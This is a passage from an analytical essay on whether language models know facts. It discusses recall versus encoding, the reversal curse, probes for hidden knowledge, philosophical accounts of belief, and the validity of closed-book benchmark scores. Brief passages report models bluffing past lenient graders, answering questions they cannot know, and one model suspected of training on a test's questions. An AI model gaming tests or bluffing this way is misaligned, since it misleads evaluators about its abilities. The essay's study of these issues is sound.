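They also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of five points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The encoding results show that Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the rare facts, whereas earlier researchers had usually blamed models' trouble with such facts on a lack of room to store them.

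### "At least one" against "all"

The different rules for counting a fact as encoded and as known would produce a gap even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two encoding prompts 99% of the time ($1-0.1^2$), but all four closed-book questions only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). Those figures are close to GPT-5's, though this hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall.

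The gap between popular and rare facts is open to the same doubt. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing a question about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one. It would then count as knowing 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones, almost exactly as Gemini 3 Pro did, but as encoding 99.8% and 98.8%. A seven-point difference on single questions would thus produce a one-point gap in encoding and a 22-point gap in knowledge. So a narrow gap in encoding alongside a wide gap in knowledge is weak evidence that rarity mainly affects recall.

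Real questions aren't independent or equally hard, so these calculations don't explain the results away. The results for GPT-5 better show how much the "all" rule matters. Of the facts it had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reversed questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, so it passed both questions in at least one direction for about 92% ($82.9+74-65$). In most of its failures to recall an encoded fact, it could therefore answer when given one part of the fact, usually the part that came first in Wikipedia, but not when given the other.

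The same figures show that the two directions were only loosely connected. If passing in one direction were independent of passing in the other, GPT-5 would have passed all four questions for 61% of the encoded facts ($0.829\times0.74$). The actual figure was only about four points higher. A stronger connection would have been unsurprising, because some facts are more familiar than others, so many should be easy or hard in both directions. The weak connection fits the suspicion that models learn the two directions separately.

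Larger Gemma 3 models encoded more facts and also recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. Direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the model with 1 billion weights to 24% with 4 billion, 37% with 12 billion and 47% with 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues argue, however, that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them. Recall failures did rise from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the smallest model had encoded only 14% of the facts, so it had few to fail to recall.

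The high encoding rates seem reliable, because they stayed high in the strongest models even when the researchers required nearly every gradable response to a prompt to be right. But the encoding prompts give the model a lot of help, typically a passage of about 100 words, much as the psychologists' tests gave people an answer's first letter. Success on these prompts shows that the model can produce Paterson's name with many cues. The closed-book questions measure how often it can do so with few.

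### Why rewording seemed not to matter

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording, which seems to conflict with the studies in which rewording a question changed the answer. They compared models' pass rates on the wordings close to Wikipedia and on the conversational ones. They made 104 comparisons, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

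These comparisons used totals, which can hide changes that cancel out, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. To detect such changes, a tester has to check whether the model gets the same facts right in both wordings.

Sampling also makes WikiProfile less sensitive, because a model can go from eight right responses to five and still pass. Studies that compare one response per wording count many smaller shifts as changes. Neither style of wording was clearly easier overall, but the answer to a particular question could still depend on its phrasing, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Phrasing may cause some of WikiProfile's recall failures, because a fact fails if the model misses it in either wording.

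### Recognising a reversed answer

When models had to produce the answer, 12 of the 13 did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. When they could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall, and that the model has the association in both directions.

But the options give the model another way to answer. Suppose it has to say which band Paterson formed, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. It can recall who played bass in each band, and for Love and Money that is Paterson. This uses the fact only in the order in which it appears in Wikipedia, so the model doesn't need to be able to recall the band from Paterson's name.

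*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that helps to decide between these explanations. Six models were trained on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, with the name first for some people and the description first for others. The models were then given a description and asked for the name. The table shows the range of scores across the six models, in per cent. The scores without options measure what share of the right answer's words appeared in the response. With four options, blind guessing would score 25%.

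| Order in training | Asked for the name, no options | Asked for the name, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9 | 65–78 |
| Description first | 85–94 | 22–31 |

When training put the name first, the models recognised names that they could hardly ever recall, as in WikiProfile. With the description first, they recalled the name easily but did little better than chance at recognising it. A two-way association wouldn't explain why, in the second case, the models did so much worse when the question included the right answer.

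Forward recall explains both results if models start from the names in the prompt. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, and in every condition at least 70% of the facts they wrote began with a name. A model that starts from a name can recall the description and compare it with the question only if the name came first in training. One model, asked to match *Abyssal Melodies* with its composer, wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him over Uriah Hawthorne.

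Lin and colleagues take the models' success with options as a sign that they understand that the name and the description belong to the same person. That may be right, but a model could understand this and still be able to recall the fact in only one direction. Their models were small, and the facts were newly learned. The web may state many of WikiProfile's facts in both orders, so GPT-5 could well have some links in both directions, but its multiple-choice answers aren't good evidence of them.

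A tester could look for a partial link by using Brown and McNeill's question. If a model can't name the band that Paterson formed, the tester can ask for the first letter of the name without offering any options. A model that did much better than guessing across many such facts would have some access to the answer when starting from the other half of the fact.

Thinking lets a model use the same forward route. It can list Glasgow bands of the 1980s, recall each one's bassist, and stop when it reaches Paterson. With thinking, GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from nine points to two. Someone who answers this way is still answering from memory, and it would be harsh to say that they don't know the fact. But the smaller gap doesn't show that the model can go straight from Paterson to the band.

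### How thinking helps recall

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't directly recall, and fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mostly helps models find what they have stored. The difference doesn't fully rule out inference, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

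With thinking, models trained to think were more often right at least once in eight tries, and also more often right nearly every time. The second improvement suggests that thinking does more than make answers more varied, because variety alone would only improve a model's chance of being right at least once. The Gemma 3 models with at least 4 billion weights, which had no such training and were only instructed to reason step by step, were more often right at least once but less often right consistently.

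Rare facts that are hard to recall seem to remain relatively hard with thinking. Thinking recovered 55% of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to recall, and 73% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues say that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest, and it did add more points on rare facts (20.1) than on popular ones (11.3), but the model had more room to improve on rare facts. For GPT-5, thinking recovered about the same share of failures on direct questions (70%) as on reversed ones (73%).

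It is less obvious why writing out steps should help a model recall a single fact than why it helps with a two-hop question. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can answer with thinking on or off. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy over answering without thinking, from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on 1,000 simpler template questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so at least part of the benefit came from the extra computation rather than from switching thinking on.

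The filler contains nothing about the question, so the additional right answers must have come from the weights. Some may have been better guesses, but this is good evidence that a model can fail to recall a fact just because it has to answer too soon. But on SimpleQA Verified, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse again.

The content of the thinking matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and put the list in the prompt, without the entry that gave the answer. The model still answered correctly, but it named the seventh king when they replaced the list with filler of the same length. Across both sets of questions, related facts helped more than filler of similar length.

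Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in human memory, where thinking of one idea makes related ones easier to recall. The example from Nepal also has a simpler explanation. A model that knows the order of the kings can go through the first nine and give the next name, without a direct link between "tenth king" and Birendra. People do this when they recite the alphabet to find the letter after Q. Whether this counts as recalling a fact with the help of thinking or as working it out depends partly on how those terms are defined.

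Related facts can also mislead. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were true, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

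### Facts that a model never states

Even many tries may not bring out a stored fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts by testing whether models could rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $A$ be a set of right answers to a question, $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones, and $S$ some way of using the model to score an answer. They define the degree of knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

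$$K=\frac{1}{|A||W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf 1[S(a)>S(w)]$$

A score can use the model's output, such as the probability that it generates the answer or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe of the model's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score does.

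They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model gave 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers added the right answer if it wasn't among them. They trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned these answers from its training. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 tries.

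One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma had a 76% chance of answering "BMW" and about a 1% chance of answering "Volvo". When asked whether particular answers were true, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" each a 98% probability. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, question how much of what probes find is hidden from the model's output. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. This difference never changed the answer because the model was so biased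 towards "yes". Correcting the bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe had almost no advantage over the output scores.

That explanation doesn't carry over directly to the factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues compared the answers to each question with one another, so a lean towards "True" that raised every answer's score equally wouldn't change their order. A more worrying result from Villuri and colleagues is that, when models generated their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted which were right at least as well as probes did. In the factual tests, the only answers on the list that the models hadn't written were right ones, so a probe might be responding to how they look. Villuri and colleagues worked with logic and maze problems, so somebody would need to run the same check on facts.

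Even if the probe is right about the Volvo, it's still debatable whether the model knows who makes it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, defend a view that allows blocked information to be knowledge. They say Kate believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, because the date was in her memory and guided what she wrote. Her panic only masked the belief, as packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking. When they worded the survey to make this sense of "believe" clear, people's answers fitted the traditional view that knowledge requires belief.

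A fact that a model recalls after some filler text fits this description well, because the fact was there but masked by the lack of time to compute. The Volvo case fits less easily. Kate would probably remember the date once she calmed down. The obstacle for Gemma is probably the BMW engine with the same name, which is part of what the model has learned and so won't pass as a panic would. In 1,000 tries, Gemma sometimes answered "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". Even Radford's defence of the examinee requires more than storage. Radford wrote "He remembers, so he knows", and explained that remembering involves being able to give the right answers.

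Gilbert Ryle held that "know" describes a capacity to get things right, and "believe" a tendency. *Knowing that p without believing that p*, a discussion of the survey paper by one of its authors, says that a view like Ryle's fits the survey results, since someone can have the capacity without the tendency. On that view, the question about Gemma is what help it needs to get the answer right. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may recall hidden facts in the right context, and a tester could try this by giving Gemma the opening of an encyclopedia article about the bus. If Gemma then named Volvo Buses, it would have the capacity and have lacked only a cue. If no prompt worked, the capacity to get the answer right would belong to the researcher using the probe.

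## What to conclude when the relations come apart

A model may use a fact to answer one kind of question but not another. Suppose a tester asks a model where Oasis played its first gig, and it answers "the Boardwalk" however the question is worded. When the tester asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the model names a different band. It correctly says that the Boardwalk was on Little Peter Street in Manchester, but when the tester asks on which street Oasis played its first gig, it says Whitworth Street West. The prediction about rewording holds for this model, but the predictions about reversal and inference fail.

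### Explaining a failed prediction

Cronbach and Meehl listed what may be wrong when a prediction from a nomological network fails. Applied to this model, the possibilities are:

- *The model lacks the knowledge.* The direct questions measured something narrower, such as a habit of writing "the Boardwalk" after certain words.
- *The further test is faulty.* Perhaps another famous band also played its first gig at the Boardwalk, so the reversed question has two right answers.
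- *The network is wrong.* The model knows the fact, but knowing a fact doesn't include being able to recall it from the other end or combine it with another fact on demand.

A faulty test is the easiest of these to check. The tester can put the sentence about Oasis and the Boardwalk in the prompt and ask the reversed question again. If the model now names Oasis, it understood the question. The same check works for the question about the street, with both facts in the prompt. Experts on Manchester bands can say whether the questions have other right answers.

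If the questions are sound, it's harder to tell whether the model doesn't know the fact or the network is wrong, because one model's answers about one fact fit either explanation. It would help to compare the model with people, and to test it on other facts that it can't reverse. If people who clearly know a fact often can't recall it in reverse, the network requires too much. If the model also abandons the other facts when a user objects, or gets them wrong in French, its grasp of them is weak in general. If it does as well on those tests as it does with facts it can reverse, reversal looks like a separate ability.

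Looking inside the model does not yet avoid these problems. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. As Millière and Buckner summarise them, the state should track the truth, fit logically with other such states, be readable by the same method in different subject areas, and guide what the model writes. Existing methods for finding such states do badly. In a separate study, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to detect which statements a model takes to be true did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

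*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that such methods are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. That's a problem in the Oasis case, because some of the model's behaviour suggests that it knows the fact and some suggests that it doesn't. A probe could help settle the case only if it had already worked on facts that the model clearly knows or clearly doesn't know.

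Changing the network of expected relations is legitimate, but it's also an easy way to explain away a failed prediction. Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who changed the network to collect new data before publishing the revised version. If a model fails to reverse facts and a tester then decides that knowing a fact doesn't require being able to reverse it, the tester should make a new prediction and test it on facts not used before. For example, the tester could predict that a user's objections will change the model's answers no more often for facts it can't reverse than for facts it can.

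### Five readings of the same answers

The strictest reading requires all four relations. When people say that someone knows a fact, they lead others to expect a range of behaviour, including the right answer to a reversed question. On this reading, if one of those expectations fails and nothing excuses the failure, the claim was wrong, so the model doesn't know where Oasis first played. Calderon and colleagues' definition is equally strict about rewording and reversal.

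People fail such tests too. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people struggle to answer, even though they know and can spell "dreamt". Nobody would conclude that they didn't know how "dreamt" ends. A defender of the strict reading could reply that a word's last two letters are an unusual cue, and that knowledge requires recall only from normal cues. But the defender would then have to say which cues are normal for a model, and a club's name may not be one if the band nearly always came first in the training text.

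On a graded reading, we don't have to conclude that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) holds that believing something just means being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want one, and be surprised to find none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. A person who has only some of them may be in what his *In Between* (2001) calls an "in-between state of belief", where it isn't quite accurate to say either that they believe it or that they don't.

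One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a child who remembers reading that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to predict her score on a quiz about dates, we can say she believes it. If we want to know whether she'll conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620, we shouldn't. Likewise, the model is close enough to knowing about the Boardwalk for someone who only asks where bands started out, but not for someone writing a history of the club. (Schwitzgebel's account is about belief, so this step to knowledge assumes that knowing involves believing.)

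Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, adapts the idea to language models by defining "belief*" as belief without any requirement of consciousness. A model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, uses it where it's relevant, rarely denies it or its obvious consequences, and doesn't drop it without new evidence. The Oasis model meets the condition about direct questions but fails the one about consequences when it gives the wrong street. Schwitzgebel judged that models from early 2025 generally fell short of belief*, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, first said iron, then ended the same response with cobalt, the correct answer.

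A grade doesn't let us predict what a model will do. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks bearded men from police line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard. Another witness picks men without beards but helps draw a man with one. Both are in between believing and not believing that the culprit had a beard, yet we'd make opposite predictions about them. Similarly, a model that can only name the club when given the band and a model that can only name the band when given the club would both be in between knowing and not knowing. Schwitzgebel would answer that a careful description lists the dispositions. That is true, but then we can make the predictions from the list, and the grade adds little.

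Other critics reject the view that belief is a pattern in behaviour and experience. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts that view with "deep" accounts, on which having a belief depends on whatever causes the pattern. Someone who accepts a deep account can say that the model's mixed answers are only mixed evidence about a state the model either has or lacks.

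Elga and Rayo propose that we state which tasks the information is available for. They compare a phone book sorted by name with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the second lets a reader quickly find out whose number 545-3899 is. Human memory can work the same way. In their example, Jack can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't come up with her name when someone asks who lives in 23-H. Saying that he believes Ogden lives there suggests he can answer both questions, and saying that he doesn't suggests he can answer neither, so an accurate description has to mention the task.

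On this fragmented reading, the model has the information about Oasis available when it's given the band and asked for the club, but not when it's given the club or asked for the street. Elga and Rayo don't think that having information available for one task is enough for belief. Like Schwitzgebel, they'd say that someone believes something if they have enough of the dispositions that go with believing it. But they point out that the philosopher David Lewis tentatively accepted a more generous rule for knowledge, under which a person knows something if any one compartment of their mind knows it. Under that rule, the model could know where Oasis first played despite its other failures.

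If it uses enough separate tasks, a description like this could fit anything, including a model that had memorised a different response to each wording. Elga and Rayo reply that the tasks should be broad enough to make the description systematic. The task "Given the entity that came first in training, asked for the other" is broad enough because it covers thousands of facts, but "Asked a question containing the word *gig*" is not.

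The two-hop failure fits this reading less well. In Elga and Rayo (2021), *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, obvious logical information becomes available in batches as a person's attention shifts, which resembles what happens when a model writes out its steps. Wolfgang Schwarz, who discusses failing to see that a chess move allows an easy checkmate, calls separate fragments a crude but promising simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access. If meaningless filler text is enough for a model to combine two facts, the obstacle may be too little processing rather than a divided store.

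One could also say that models have a different kind of knowledge. The four relations were designed for people, and a system that learned from text may have a regular pattern of its own. Freiesleben recommends starting with the human network but accepts that the one for models may differ. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, also warns against judging models by philosophers' conditions for human knowledge. Broersen counts a model's answers as its knowledge, much as we speak of the knowledge in a text, but argues that models don't base their own conversation on it. On this reading, the model knows where Oasis first played, in a sense that implies it will answer correctly when the question is reworded but not when it is reversed.

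People could weaken the definition of this kind of knowledge to match whatever models do, and that is a risk. If models also failed when a question was reworded, someone could remove that relation from the network too, and "knows" would mean only that the model once gave the right answer. Readers will also still understand "knows" in its human sense, which is Freiesleben's reason for starting with the human network. A separate term would reduce the confusion, but the new network would still have to yield predictions that could turn out false.

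The last option is to stop using "knows" for models. The word seems to do more harm than good if it makes people expect abilities that a model lacks and a tester can simply report which questions the model answers. For example, the tester would report only that the model names the club when given the band. Millière and Buckner describe a milder version, in which talk of a model's beliefs is a useful pretence.

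Schwitzgebel doubts that people could keep avoiding the word "knows". Suppose one robot in a nursing home goes straight to the drawer where the pills are, and another has to search for them. Staff will need a short way to express the difference, and "it knows where the pills are" is the obvious one. They might invent a new word, but they would use it much as they now use "knows". Dropping the word also doesn't help anyone predict how the Oasis model will respond to a question nobody has tried.

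| Reading | Does the model know where Oasis first played? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | People would fail to know many ordinary facts |
| Graded | Partly, depending on what we want to predict | Opposite patterns can get the same grade |
| Fragmented | It has the information when given the band and asked for the club; Lewis's rule would allow a plain yes | Tasks defined too narrowly only list behaviour |
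| Another kind of knowledge | Yes, in a sense special to models | The network can shrink to fit any failure |
| No use of "knows" | No verdict, only a record of its answers | People need a word for what they expect next |

### Slips, obstacles and excuses

All the readings that use the word "know" need some way to excuse failures in performance that don't reflect a lack of competence.

Schwitzgebel describes how we judge such cases in people. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but doesn't tell a thirsty guest because he wants to keep it. We excuse his silence because it's limited to a narrow range of circumstances and would end when the guest left. If Joe denied having any beer and had no such motive, we'd expect other failures too. Schwitzgebel thinks no rule covers every case, so we have to judge how widespread the failures are and how much the circumstances in which they occur matter.

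Some excuses for a wrong answer are easy to test. The model might have named the wrong band because of an unlucky sample, which the tester can check by asking the question eight times. If the model answered wrongly one time in ten, independently, it would get all eight wrong in only one of every 100 million such tests ($0.1^8$). The model might also have had too little computation to find the answer. If so, filler text or thinking before the answer should help.

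It's much harder to excuse the model by saying that it knows the fact but has no link from the club to the band. The missing link is an obstacle whenever a question starts from the club, so the failure isn't confined to special circumstances. The same excuse would also work for a model that had never read about Oasis, since we could say that it knows where the band first played and only lacks a link from the question to the answer. No result could count against a claim defended this way. To keep the claim testable, the tester should name the obstacle in advance, remove it without supplying the answer, and count the failure against the claim if the model still gets the question wrong.

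Models should be held to the same standard as people. Schwitzgebel points out that human believers are often inconsistent and bad at drawing inferences, so we shouldn't demand too much of models. Millière and Buckner note that people sometimes accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, and psychologists don't infer from this that people can't reason.

But applying the same standard to Jack and the model also means asking both for the same evidence. Jack's saying "I know this, don't tell me" is weak evidence that he knows, and so is the fact that he would probably recognise Ogden's name, though both incline us to excuse him. He may recognise the name just by going from it to the apartment, as models may do with multiple-choice options. It would be more informative to give Jack and the model the same partial cue, such as the first letter of the missing name, and the same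 chance to think. If the model did as well as Jack, anyone who credits him with knowledge would need a reason not to credit the model.

### Whether the relations go together

Schwitzgebel admits that his account would be of little use if in-between cases were the norm. Saying that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge is helpful because people who show some signs of a belief usually show the others. If passing one test for a fact doesn't make a model more likely to pass another test for it, "knows" will be a poor guide to what the model can do.

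Cronbach and Meehl imagined a similar case, in which a psychologist builds an intelligence test from seven tasks and finds that scores on four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, rise and fall together. Scores on the other three, including reaction time, don't, so the psychologist revises the idea of intelligence to fit the four. Results for models could likewise lead researchers to drop reversal from the idea of knowledge.

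The table shows invented results for two models, each tested on eight facts. W stands for rewording, R for reversal, I for inference and S for stability.

| Fact | Unified W | Unified R | Unified I | Unified S | Scattered W | Scattered R | Scattered I | Scattered S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
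| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 6 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 7 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Both models score 50% on every test, so four separate benchmarks couldn't tell them apart. To see the difference, a tester has to compare results fact by fact. Let $p_X$ and $p_Y$ be the shares of facts that pass tests $X$ and $Y$, and $p_{XY}$ the share that pass both. The correlation is

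$$\phi=\frac{p_{XY}-p_Xp_Y}{\sqrt{p_X(1-p_X)\,p_Y(1-p_Y)}}$$

For the unified model, every pair of tests has $p_{XY}=0.5$ and a correlation of 1. For the scattered model, $p_{XY}=0.25$ and the correlation is 0, so passing one test for a fact doesn't make the model more likely to pass another. The scattered model still passes all four tests for fact 1, so on the strict reading it knows that fact, although this would occasionally happen by chance alone.

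Some pairs of relations have been tested. WikiProfile tests rewording and reversal on the same facts. When GPT-5 answers without thinking, its success on direct questions is only weakly related to its success on reversed ones. The correlation works out to about 0.2, and the highest value possible with those pass rates is about 0.77.

Dutta and colleagues used rewording only to choose which facts to test for stability, so their results can't show whether facts that fail in some wordings are also easier to argue a model out of. Slocum and colleagues tested both inference and resistance to argument on the false claims they implanted. When the claim was in the prompt, models used it in inference but often gave it up when challenged. After training on synthetic documents, the results of the two tests matched more closely. How closely the relations are connected may therefore depend on how the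 model got the information. Nobody seems to have published results for all four relations on the same set of facts.

Even a strong correlation between correct answers wouldn't prove that they came from one piece of knowledge, since a model may have learned each answer about a famous fact separately. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing facts that are about equally common in the training text.

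It would be more convincing to run an experiment. Researchers could take facts that a model can't reverse, train it on the reversed sentences for half of them, and then test inference and stability for all of them. If the extra training improved only the reversed answers, reversal would look like a separate skill. If the model also began to combine those facts with others and defend them against objections, we would have much better reason to treat the relations as signs of one thing. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check for school tests, in which a test is a poor measure of ability if coaching raises pupils' scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork.

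## Whether closed-book scores measure knowledge

Few people see a model's answers fact by fact. They see one figure, such as 73% on a closed-book test, and take it to mean that the model knows about 73% of facts like the ones in the test. That inference has four premises:

- *The questions represent the domain.* The tested facts are a fair sample of the facts that the conclusion covers.
- *A correct answer shows knowledge.* The model didn't just guess, and the grader was right to accept the answer.
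- *A wrong or missing answer shows ignorance.* The model didn't hold back an answer it had, and neither the wording nor the answer key was at fault.
- *Any errors balance.* If some answers pass without knowledge and others fail despite it, there are about as many of each.

To infer knowledge from a closed-book score, a tester also has to decide what "knows" means. It could mean, for example, giving the right answer however the question is worded. The score is calculated the same way whichever meaning the tester picks.

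### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models take a test on 1,000 facts. Model A knows fewer of them than model B but is luckier with the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known | 600 | 700 |
| Right answers on known facts | 570 | 665 |
| Right answers on unknown facts | 160 | 65 |
| Score | 73% | 73% |
| Right answers that reflect knowledge | 78% | 91% |

Anyone who takes the score at face value overestimates model A's knowledge by 13 points and model B's by 3.

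Let $K$ be the share of facts a model knows, $h$ the share of known facts it answers correctly, and $g$ the share of unknown facts it answers correctly. Its score $S$ is then

$$S=Kh+(1-K)g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K=\frac{S-g}{h-g}$$

Both models have $h=0.95$, but $g$ is 0.40 for model A and about 0.22 for model B. A third model with the same $h$ that knew 73% of the facts would score 73% only if its $g$ were 0.135. There's no reason to expect that particular value, since $g$ depends on how guessable the questions are and how readily the model guesses.

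### Which facts a test covers

None of the main tests draws its facts at random from a domain. When Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified, they removed 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI developers use their content. That probably left the test with a larger share of facts that are in models' training data. Near the end of the process, they discarded 73 questions that the leading models all got right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score fell from 58.4% to 55.6%.

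Picking questions that certain models fail also puts those models at a disadvantage. The filter used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the original SimpleQA. The F-scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, the successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 4.4 and 4.0 points lower, while GPT-5's was 1.8 points higher. The filter may explain part of this difference.

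Other tests choose their questions differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, which starts from questions that interest many users and keeps only those that are hard for models and whose answers are in Wikipedia. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to write 6,000 questions that only an expert should be able to answer, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models hadn't changed.

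### Right answers without knowledge

As with the Florence shortcut, a model can answer correctly by guessing from a category. For example, it could guess that the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born in Algiers, and be right. SimpleQA Verified asks for his exact date of birth, which is very hard to guess.

Zheng and colleagues measured how readily models answer when they can't know the answer. They wrote 3,000 questions about invented people and future events, for which the only good response was to admit not knowing. Larger models did worse. The test doesn't measure how often guesses are right. To estimate that, a tester could ask where an invented Algerian artist was born. The more often the model says Algiers, the weaker the evidence that its answer about Racim reflects knowledge.

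A model may also have seen the test questions in training, which researchers call contamination. It can still learn facts this way. People learn where Oasis first played by reading it somewhere, and a quiz page is as good a source as a biography. The main problem is that the test questions become a less representative sample of what the model knows. A model that has read the answers to all 1,000 test questions may know those facts but few others like them, and may recall each one only when asked in the test's wording.

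It is unclear how common this is. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They also rewrote 100 questions to describe the subject indirectly instead of naming it, and the average accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points. They attribute the drop to reliance on familiar wording. But the model first has to work out what the description refers to, so some of the drop could be a failure to combine two facts. Ordinary paraphrases raised GPT-4o's score by 8.9 points, so the results seem to be very noisy.

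Two of their other figures are weaker than they look. They report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions, but that includes every case where a model restored one missing word, which it could often do from context. They also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than by comparing scores on contaminated and clean questions.

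A more direct check for contamination is to publish some questions and keep others private. Artificial Analysis did this with 86 models in October 2026. Net scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points, with the public questions slightly harder. Models that had memorised the public questions should have done better on them, so contamination doesn't seem to be raising scores on this test much. A single model could still be contaminated without changing the average noticeably. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on SimpleQA Verified's questions.

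Lenient grading adds more false successes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models grade several popular tests and may occasionally accept a bluff. Even a careful grader has to decide how close an answer must be. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. That range is fair to a model that answers 2,111,532 when the recorded figure is 2,111,578, but it gives the same credit to a model that knows only that there were about 2.1 million.

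### Wrong answers despite knowledge

Strict grading lowers scores. When Haas and colleagues added ranges of acceptable values to the numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

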